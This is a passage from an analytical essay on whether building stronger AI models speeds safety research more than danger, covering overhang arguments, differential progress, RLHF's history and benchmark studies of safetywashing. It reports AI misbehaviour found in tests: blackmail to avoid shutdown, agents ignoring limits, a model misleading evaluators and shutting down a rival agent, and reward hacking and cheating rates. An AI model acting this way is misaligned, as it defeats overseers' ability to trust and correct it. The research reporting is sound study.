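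Some history supports his view. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said in 2023 that the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Pachocki's best example is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. This became possible only when models learned to reason at length. But Pachocki also reports that OpenAI can rely on the method less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down.

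As with Byrnes's endgame safety, the counterargument gives no reason to hurry. Researchers will be better at studying the failures of stronger models if they already understand the failures of current ones. They often remove a behaviour without explaining it. Leike reports that fairly simple extra training cut one group of failures, including blackmail to avoid shutdown, to almost zero in Anthropic's tests. Yudkowsky and Soares would still want to know why the models behaved that way.

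Newer models keep adding to the list. Pachocki notes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits that went with the values they had learned. Why they respected one boundary and not the others looks like a good research question, and studying it does not require a stronger model. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the current approach a dead end for alignment, so they do not expect such research to make it safe. But people who are more hopeful about the approach have more reason to do the research.

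### The dilemma

Suppose the developer in the opening example shows that K is missing. If K is coming anyway, the developer's extra push is not needed for safety. If it isn't, the push helps cause the danger that comes with K.

Most real cases fall in between, because the work brings K forward by some amount of time, *d*. Safety researchers get K that much earlier, but if K comes as part of a generally stronger model, *t*<sub>D</sub> probably moves forward by about as much. When a developer argues that rivals would soon build the same model, it is arguing that *d* is small. A small *d* reduces both the harm and the benefit, so it cannot turn a net harm into a net benefit. A developer therefore cannot consistently claim both that a competitor would release the model next month and that safety research depends on its building the model now.

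One option is to work on a capability that brings *t*<sub>K</sub> forward and leaves *t*<sub>D</sub> roughly where it was. ARIA's original plan was an attempt at this. Pachocki mentions another opportunity. He thinks OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics in particular if it focused on that, which might suit provable safety. OpenAI gives mathematics low priority because it sees more urgency in automated alignment research and in recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.

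The dilemma is also weaker when K is coming but safety researchers will not be able to use it. A competitor might keep its best model to itself, or offer it only through a public interface that does not allow the necessary experiments. The developer does then have something to add, but the researchers' problem is access, which an agreement with the competitor could provide without anyone training another frontier model.

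Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI that others build or misuse, for example by securing computer systems before attackers get in. This case is harder because the danger is coming anyway, though faster training may add to it, and a defence that arrives late may be worthless. Whether this defence works depends on whether the new models help defenders more than attackers. Pachocki does not think the argument justifies racing. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

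### If others will build it anyway

Leike dealt with an early form of the dilemma in *Alignment MVP* (2022), while he was at OpenAI. He acknowledged that an AI built to speed up alignment research might be close to one that speeds up AI progress even more, since the day-to-day work is so similar. But he thought AI would very likely automate machine learning research regardless, and that limited model capability was the main thing holding this back. If so, he argued, work on an automated alignment researcher would not change the overall rate of progress. In his interview with Filan a year later, he described the job as speeding up alignment relative to everything else.

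His forecast was good. AI now does much of the work of machine learning research, and a researcher would have achieved very little by refusing to use it for alignment. But the argument supports only the conclusion that people should direct capable AI towards safety once it exists. It assumes that their work doesn't affect when such AI arrives, so it can't be a reason to make it arrive sooner.

Whether the capability is coming anyway also depends on who is deciding. The frontier laboratories will go ahead whatever a single alignment researcher or ARIA does. If one of those laboratories held back, only its few rivals would be left to build the capability, and nobody would be left if the whole industry did. Pachocki says OpenAI focuses on recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but in the same essay he denies that greatly accelerating the research is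 the right choice for the field collectively. If several laboratories reason this way, each may be right that the others will go ahead, but the progress they call inevitable results from their combined decisions.

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* makes a similar point about researchers, arguing that their small accelerations would quickly add up if they all thought this way. Suppose capability doubles every year, and one discovery raises it by 10%. Every later threshold then arrives log<sub>2</sub>(1.1) ≈ 0.14 years, or about seven weeks, sooner. Ten such discoveries bring each threshold forward by more than 16 months. The essay also warns that a small early push on an exponential curve has large consequences later. The gap in capability does keep widening, but each discovery still brings later thresholds forward by only seven weeks unless it also speeds up growth, perhaps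 by attracting investment.

These figures assume that nobody else would have made the same discoveries. If a rival would have made one of them a month later, that discovery speeds up AI progress by at most a month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay at only two or three days, so *d* may be small even for a leading company.

But ideas that look obvious in retrospect can take a long time to spread. The same essay gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and laboratories then began training models to do it. So a developer who says K is coming anyway should be able to say who will build it and roughly when.

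### Whether progress now prevents a jump later

An overhang exists when people already have the chips, money or ideas for a much stronger model but have not used them. The stronger case for an early endgame, which Byrnes rejects, relies on the worry that an overhang will build up during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capability afterwards.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a well-known version of the argument in a 2023 essay that *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and for takeoff to be slow, where takeoff is the move from the first AGI to much more powerful systems. An earlier AGI would leave less spare computing power for a sudden leap. A slower takeoff would give researchers more time to learn from real systems.

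This would escape the dilemma, because pushing now could lengthen *t*<sub>D</sub> − *t*<sub>K</sub>, though it would leave less time before takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* states the extra premise this requires, which is that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it. Suppose a push shortens the time before takeoff by one year and lengthens takeoff by *r* years. The trade is worthwhile only if a year during takeoff is worth more than 1/*r* years before it. That means more than two years if *r* is 0.5, and more than ten if *r* is 0.1.

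The value of *r* depends on what happens after a delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models. In one, laboratories soon catch up with where they would have been without the delay, so *r* is close to 1. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so *r* is zero. AI Impacts thinks the reality is somewhere between the two models but does not know where.

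A commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* (2024) imagined a three-year pause during which three new generations of chips appeared, each four times as good as the last, making computing 64 times cheaper. If algorithms improved just as much, and the amount developers were willing to spend doubled each year, the first big training run after the pause would be 64 × 64 × 8, or about 33,000, times as large in effect as one before the pause.

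The post argues that a pause would slow these other things down too. Chip makers would expect less demand and invest less, and fewer people would enter the field. If hardware, algorithms and spending all advanced at half the commenter's pace, the jump would be about 180-fold. The commenter replied that video games and the use of existing models would sustain demand for chips. Another reader thought most of the overhang would remain if the pause covered only the largest training runs. That seems right, since everyone could keep improving algorithms and selling AI.

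Even a large overhang does harm only if developers use it up quickly. According to the post, if the takeoff would otherwise have lasted a couple of years, researchers would lose much time only if developers used up the overhang within months. New data centres and large training runs also take time.

The overhang argument concerns a pause, which is a much bigger step than declining to speed up. If our developer keeps its current pace, the industry will go on using new chips as they arrive, and very little overhang will build up. The argument is therefore weakest as a reason for a developer to go faster than it already does, which is how a developer is most likely to use it.

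More investment could even make the takeoff faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that this happens if takeoff starts before investment has reached its maximum, as it might if AGI comes soon. Part of the reason is that the computing power used to train a large model can then run many copies of it, which can quickly find software improvements that people had missed. The paper's model is only illustrative, and the title shows that the author also worries about pauses. But it does mean that we can't assume the sign of *r*.

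A developer who relies on the overhang argument should also try to limit the supply of chips, or at least not increase it. Readers of Altman's essay pointed out that he later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the computing power he had said he was worried about. A commenter on the 2024 post who shared that concern proposed delaying new chip factories, because a lost factory is harder to make up for than a lost year of software research.

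In 2023, the premise about valuable time was a reason to reach the takeoff sooner, with less spare computing power. But in January 2026, Leike wrote that AI had begun to automate AI research and that recursive self-improvement was under way, which might leave little time to work out how to align superintelligence. If he is right, the most valuable time has already started, and anyone who accepts the premise should want to prolong it.

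## Does the work speed up safety more than danger?

Most capability work helps both safety and danger, so premise 6 depends on which gains more.

### Differential progress

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that people should slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. He doubted that anyone could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. For example, they could try to develop vaccines and antiviral drugs before anyone has better biological weapons.

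Bostrom also counted superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects few people would classify it that way today. He adds that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research policy. Sandberg, a co-author, explains it at more length in a later chapter, also called *Differential Technology Development*, and lists three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, defensive technologies reduce the harm it does, and substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk. His clearest example is encryption that quantum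 computers cannot break. Engineers are building it before quantum computers can crack today's codes, and their work doesn't help anyone build a quantum computer.

AI safety research often makes AI more capable as a side effect, and greater capability in turn affects safety. The AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, which get better at avoiding harmful answers as they become more capable, but may also get better at deceiving people.

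### The test as arithmetic

Suppose that safety work needs nine more years at today's pace, and that dangerous systems are six years away. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If nothing changes, people will finish 6/9, or 67%, of the work in time. A developer then proposes a push that multiplies the pace of safety work by *s* and the pace of capability by *c*. Dangerous systems now arrive in 6/*c* years and the safety work takes 9/*s* years, so the share done in time is

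(6/*c*) / (9/*s*) = 67% × *s*/*c*

If *s* is 1.5 and *c* is 1.2, dangerous systems arrive in five years, the safety work takes six years, and the share rises to 83%. If both paces double, the share stays at 67%. A developer who shows that its next model would double the speed of alignment research therefore still has to show how much the model would speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

Some safety work can't go faster no matter how good AI becomes. Legislatures take time to pass laws, and some trials have to follow people for a year. Suppose that three of the nine years can't be shortened or overlap with the rest. The time needed is then 3 + 6/*s* years, and doubling both paces lowers the share to 50%.

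| Safety pace (*s*) | Capability pace (*c*) | Years until dangerous systems | Share done if all the work can speed up | Share done if three years cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 5 | 83% | 71% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 100% | 67% |

If three years of the safety work can't be sped up and capability goes twice as fast, the rest of the safety work has to go four times as fast to keep the share at 67%. If capability goes more than three times as fast, no value of *s* is high enough. Some of the time needed to test new models may be fixed in this way. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that when each model helps build the next one sooner, developers have less time to verify that the new model is safe before it starts helping too.

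The calculation measures how much of the safety work is done, not how much protection it provides. If safety measures only help once they are complete, finishing 83% of the work may be no better than finishing 67%. The calculation also treats *s* and *c* as constant, but a push may raise *c* first, since safety researchers benefit only after the new model exists and they have learned to use it.

### Estimating the two multipliers

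A push affects *c* in two ways. It brings stronger models sooner, by an amount that depends on what other developers would have done, and those models then speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, comes close to measuring the second effect. It found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

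Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the current pace was 1.9 times that of March 2024 to October 2025. The researchers would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a multiplier of about 1.7 from AI alone.

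That number is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on harder ones. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders can't resolve much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

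People have also been bad at predicting *c*. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A developer that promises its next model will speed up capability research only a little should explain why its forecast is better than earlier ones.

Estimating *s* is harder still, because researchers have no agreed scale for how close they are to aligning a much stronger system, though they can measure particular failures such as sycophancy. Alignment researchers' own estimates of how much faster they work with AI would probably exaggerate *s*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff, in informal polls, put their productivity with the best internal model at around 12 times what it would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR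 treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. The company's measured pace had only about doubled.

In the poll Leike described, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which suggests a much lower number. If output is proportional to staff, and this was the most they would give up, the tools raised output per person by a factor of 1.1 to 1.3 (1/0.9 to 1/0.75). Models have improved a lot since then, so *s* is probably higher now. But if *c* is 1.7 and three of the nine years are fixed, the rest of the safety work has to go about 2.6 times as fast to keep the share at 67%, and nobody has shown that it does.

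A developer could get better evidence from an experiment than from a poll. It could give comparable teams the same safety problems, let only some of them use the new model, and have outsiders judge the results without knowing which teams had it. The experiment would cost little compared with training a frontier model, and would provide an estimate of *s*, at least for the problems it covered.

### How human feedback became a product

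The best-known capability externality came from alignment research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI on people's ratings. Scalable oversight is meant to improve this training. Paul Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began developing it at OpenAI in 2017. He wanted a basic method for training AI on human judgements, so that researchers could later extend it to tasks that people find hard to judge.

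OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in late 2022. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses RLHF as its example of a safety technique that also improves performance. The blogger yegonkim calls RLHF a crucial ingredient in making language models useful in *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*.

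Christiano (2023) defends the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the simple solutions and seen how those fail. Debate and recursive reward modelling build directly on RLHF. He also thinks the work had a small effect on AI progress, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and other methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. His wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

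One commenter thought this was far too low. He argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy to use and had been trained for conversation. He expected that training on well-written dialogues would have had a similar effect.

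The evidence in the discussion doesn't settle this. OpenAI had released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, and Christiano considered the difference between them modest. Another reader had tried the earlier model on dialogue and found ChatGPT clearly better, but OpenAI may have changed other things too. The first commenter later cited Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved chatbot, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF. This example relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney, and others thought Microsoft had just done the training badly.

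Their estimates of the damage were closer than you might expect from their argument. Christiano thought the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the commenter thought 8 to 16 weeks. In the first illustration, dangerous systems were six years away and there were nine years of safety work to do. If those systems arrive four weeks sooner, RLHF has to save at least six weeks of safety work to keep the share done in time from falling. If they arrive 16 weeks sooner, it has to save at least 24 weeks.

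A saving of that size seems possible for a method that so much later research builds on. But the calculation leaves out the commenter's main worry besides speed, that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race and made regulation harder. It also attributes ChatGPT's whole effect to RLHF, though some of it had other causes.

Another commenter argued that the work could not have been good, because it made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, and that people have to weigh the harm against the benefit. He is right that a harmful side effect doesn't make the whole project harmful. But if the work gave safety researchers RLHF sooner, it did the same for everyone building products.

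Christiano made a more damaging concession about timing. He had expected methods more advanced than RLHF, such as debate, to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He was wrong about when K would be useful for safety, so going early helped less than he had expected.

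### When the risk is low because models are weak

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, the company raised the rating partly because of how Claude Mythos 5 behaved in controlled tests. For instance, the model misled evaluators about the quality of its work and shut down another agent that was competing with it.

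METR reviewed the rating in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

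The reason for a low rating matters when the next model is more capable. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, a 1% chance that it could cause a catastrophe if it tried, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2.5%, even though the alignment training and safeguards are as good as before. These numbers are made up, but a plan to get K from a generally stronger model removes the limit METR was relying on.

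A developer with such a plan can't use the low rating of its current models as evidence that the next one will be safe. It has to say what will replace the limit. In the example, the chance of a hidden goal or of failed safeguards would have to fall by a combined factor of 50 before anyone relied on the new model.

METR found that the evidence for alignment training's success was too weak to rely on, but did not find that the training had failed. Stronger AI might help researchers get better evidence, for instance by auditing models more thoroughly. But the auditor would also need to be trustworthy, and the limit on models' capabilities may disappear before researchers have that evidence. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

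One limit already shows signs of weakening. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that the company has now reached it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to be monitoring all activity in its AI development, and to have made its AI harder to steal, by the time it reaches the threshold.

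### Problems with the concept

Differential progress requires someone to decide which technologies are protective, and Nielsen thinks this is often much harder than it sounds. He has found that well-informed people call the answer obvious but give opposite answers. For example, many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it looked purely defensive, would make the United States more likely to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side.

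Experts can also fail to see a dangerous use. Sandberg describes how Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no use for it. American engineers then used his work to develop stealth bombers. Sandberg still thinks people can often classify a technology correctly if its effects are direct. He expects them to do worse with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and hard to predict.

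A frontier model is about as general-purpose as a technology can be, so Sandberg's distinction counts against the claim that a stronger general model is protective. It counts much less against building better tools for checking proofs. Nielsen does not reject the concept, and finds it at least plausible that using superintelligence to develop protective technology will be essential. He recommends that people regularly reassess what counts as protective and get independent judgements from varied sources. Here, that means the developer who wants to train the model should not be the only one estimating *s* and *c*.

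Another objection is that safety methods do not spread automatically. Nielsen points out that even if one developer builds an AI that respects human values, its enemies may build one that doesn't. Small teams can often outperform a frontier system a few years after it appears, so the number of developers who need to adopt a method may keep growing. Those who have a safety technology may also fail to use it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks to prevent unauthorised use, but Sandberg notes that military resentment delayed the locks for years, and that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

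Developers gain the safety speedup *s* only if they adopt the new methods, but the capability speedup *c* may also reach those that don't. Suppose a push gives *s* = 1.5 and *c* = 1.2. A developer that adopts the safety methods completes 83% of the work in time. One that ignores them but benefits from the same capability advances completes only 56% (five years out of nine), down from 67% without the push. If a single careless developer can cause a catastrophe, the push may have increased the risk.

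RLHF spread widely, but it also made products better. This complicates differential progress, because developers have the strongest reasons to adopt safety methods that also improve capability. Methods that only make systems safer are more likely to need regulation or customer pressure to be adopted. Researchers can help by reducing what developers give up when they use safety methods.

### Advancing some capabilities and restricting others

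Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* applies the idea to individual capabilities. The research group presents the paper as unfinished, but it is one of the more concrete proposals for separating K from the danger. Many plans for an international AI project would give it control over all AI development above a certain amount of computing power. Forethought objects that this would also hold back the capabilities that help people manage AI.

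The proposal would restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research and development. Once AI can fully automate that work, Forethought expects progress to become extremely fast, leaving people little time to respond. Above a set amount of computing power, only the international project could train models meant to automate machine learning research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Other companies might need permission for any large training run. A looser version would let them train any model that did not meaningfully improve the automation of AI research.

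Governments would meanwhile pay for helpful capabilities through grants, prizes or promises to buy the finished product. Forethought's examples include AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Forethought would like AI to become superhuman in these areas before more general or dangerous systems arrive, as AI did in chess and Go. Countries outside the project might have less reason to race if they could use the results, and some abilities, such as finding good treaties, benefit a country even when its rival has them.

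Forethought acknowledges two main difficulties. The rules have to cover every sufficiently dangerous capability, and other people must not be able to add a banned ability to a permitted model with a little extra training. A reader also asked where the line for automating AI research would fall. Forethought argues in the proposal that a law can work without a precise boundary, as the law against fraud does, especially when only a few companies can afford such large training runs. That argument is reasonable for obvious violations but less convincing for a general coding model, which is useful to almost every business and also speeds up AI research.

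The proposal also poses a problem for supporters of automated alignment research, because the capability they most want is close to the one Forethought most wants to restrict. An international project could use that capability for safety under supervision, but a private developer could not claim that building it was differential progress in Forethought's sense.

### Can the useful capabilities be separated?

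Theorem proving looks the easiest to separate. The narrow prover proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues could raise *s* for software security with little effect on *c*. But general models have produced the best results so far, and ARIA hopes laboratories will use its proof tools to improve them. Models that learn from proofs may also get better at programming, which is useful for building AI.

Research on critique is harder to separate from capabilities research because a better critic can also be used to train better models. Google DeepMind's debate training kept the judge reliable, but it also made the model slightly better at mathematics. The gain could be larger on tasks where developers can't reliably score answers. yegonkim expects alignment research to contribute a great deal to automated AI researchers because better critics would help evaluate research, which is one of the hardest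 parts of building such systems.

Developers can limit the spillover by using a critic only to audit finished models and keeping its judgements out of training. This gives up the method's main commercial benefit and perhaps some safety, because training against a good critic can remove flaws that an audit would only find. A separate critic that does not learn may also fall behind the model it audits.

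Research skill is the hardest of the three to separate, because making a model honest takes much the same abilities as making it more capable. Alignment research may need more conceptual judgement, so training on that might favour safety a little, but nobody has shown how to do it reliably. A developer can still choose how to use the skill. If it gives a new model's research time to safety first, *s* can rise before *c* does. A developer who wants this to count in its favour should say before training how much of the model's time will go to safety, and for how long, and let outsiders check that it does so.

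## Are the claimed safety gains real?

To estimate *s*, the speedup to safety work, we have to be able to recognise a safety gain. Suppose our developer announces that its new model scores 14 points higher than the old one on a truthfulness test. The new model may be more honest, or it may just know more and so make fewer mistakes. In the second case, the developer has reported a capability gain as a safety gain.

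Safety-washing can mean mislabelling a gain as a safety gain, or claiming a safety purpose for work that the company would have done anyway. Benchmark scores can help expose a mislabelled gain, but to judge a stated purpose, we have to compare what the company said with what it did.

### Separating safety scores from capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They studied 26 chat models in four steps:

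1. They collected each model's scores on 12 general benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and the same spread.
3. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model, using a technique called principal component analysis. This single number captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
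4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

The measure in step 4 is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If there are *n* models with no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then

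ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here are five invented models with their scores on two general benchmarks and three safety tests. The two general benchmarks have the same average and spread across the models, so each model's capability score amounts to the average of its two general benchmark scores.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding flattery |
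|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 35 | 42 | 61 | 88 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 40 | 48 | 74 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 45 | 57 | 50 | 66 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 58 | 71 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 69 | 66 | 59 |

The truthfulness ranking matches the capability ranking except that C and D swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The same calculation gives −0.1 for resisting jailbreaks and −0.9 for avoiding flattery. If these were real results, a developer could expect almost any stronger model to do better on truthfulness but would have to work on jailbreaks separately, and flattery would tend to get worse as models got stronger.

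For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. The average correlation between two of their general benchmarks was 0.68. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. Their main results were as follows:

| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
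| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that judges prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 0.78 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
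| Not telling users what they want to hear (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with capability. Some of these look like obvious measures of safety, and it is hard to tell from a benchmark's description whether it will correlate highly with capability.

Calibration, or having the right amount of confidence in one's answers, is a good example. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and is right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is a common measure that averages the squared gap between prediction and outcome, so lower is better. The more accurate model gets 0.09 and the other gets 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score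 had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. A developer that reports a better Brier score may therefore have built a more accurate model without improving its calibration.

Warnings from a benchmark's creators don't always prevent this. The bias benchmark BBQ includes questions whose answers are stated in the text, as a control for the ambiguous questions that test for bias. Scores on this control correlated with capability at 0.77. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a safety metric.

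### Whether the pattern holds for newer models

These correlations come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are now outdated. Most later studies have looked at agents and generally find a weaker link between capability and safety.

*PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its rating on a popular leaderboard. In a red-teaming competition the same year, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. The organisers found little connection between a model's capability and its security, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Anthropic's models held up best, including a small, older one.

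*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. The correlation between R-Judge scores and capability, measured by a test of general knowledge, was 0.71 when the scoring gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe ones.

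The same study shows how misleading small samples can be. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. More capable models also seemed more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, but this correlation weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. I would therefore not put much weight on any single correlation, including those of Ren and colleagues, who had only 26 chat models.

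Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on the developer. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining differences on blackmail and leaking, and more than half on jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each developer had only a few models in the study. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) similarly attributes changes in safety between model generations largely to safety training and fine-tuning, rather than to general capability alone.

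### Gray Swan's tracker and the spread in cheating

Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests AI models, launched the newest comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, on 1 December. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI gets a good score without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

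The ranking seems to reflect who developed a model more than how capable it is. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are among the strongest public models, but OpenAI and Anthropic models took all of the top seven places, and Gray Swan's list of low scorers includes Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic's mid-sized line. The order was also different on the tracker's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on that test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time.

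Two other studies of cheating had similar results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability increased, and concludes that the details of a model's training matter a lot. The rates were fairly similar, at 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

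*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents hard assignments and planted ways to cheat. For example, an agent had to use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata pointed to a file with the answer. An agent that noticed this was counted as cheating only if it tried to read the file. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75%.

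Some models rank among the best or worst on both benchmarks, but the results for GPT-6 Astra differ sharply. Gray Swan puts it among the models with the lowest rates, all under 10%, while it cheated 47% of the time in *CheatBench*. The software a model runs in also affects how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues ran Muse Spark 1.3 in a general-purpose agent program instead of its developer's own, its cheating rate rose from 42% to 97%, even though the underlying model was the same.

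Older models cheated less in *CheatBench*, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. Averaged over four tasks, the cheating rate was 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate for OpenAI's models barely changed, from 56% for GPT-5 to roughly 60% for GPT-6 Astra. Greater capability probably creates more opportunities to cheat, but it doesn't determine how often a model takes them.

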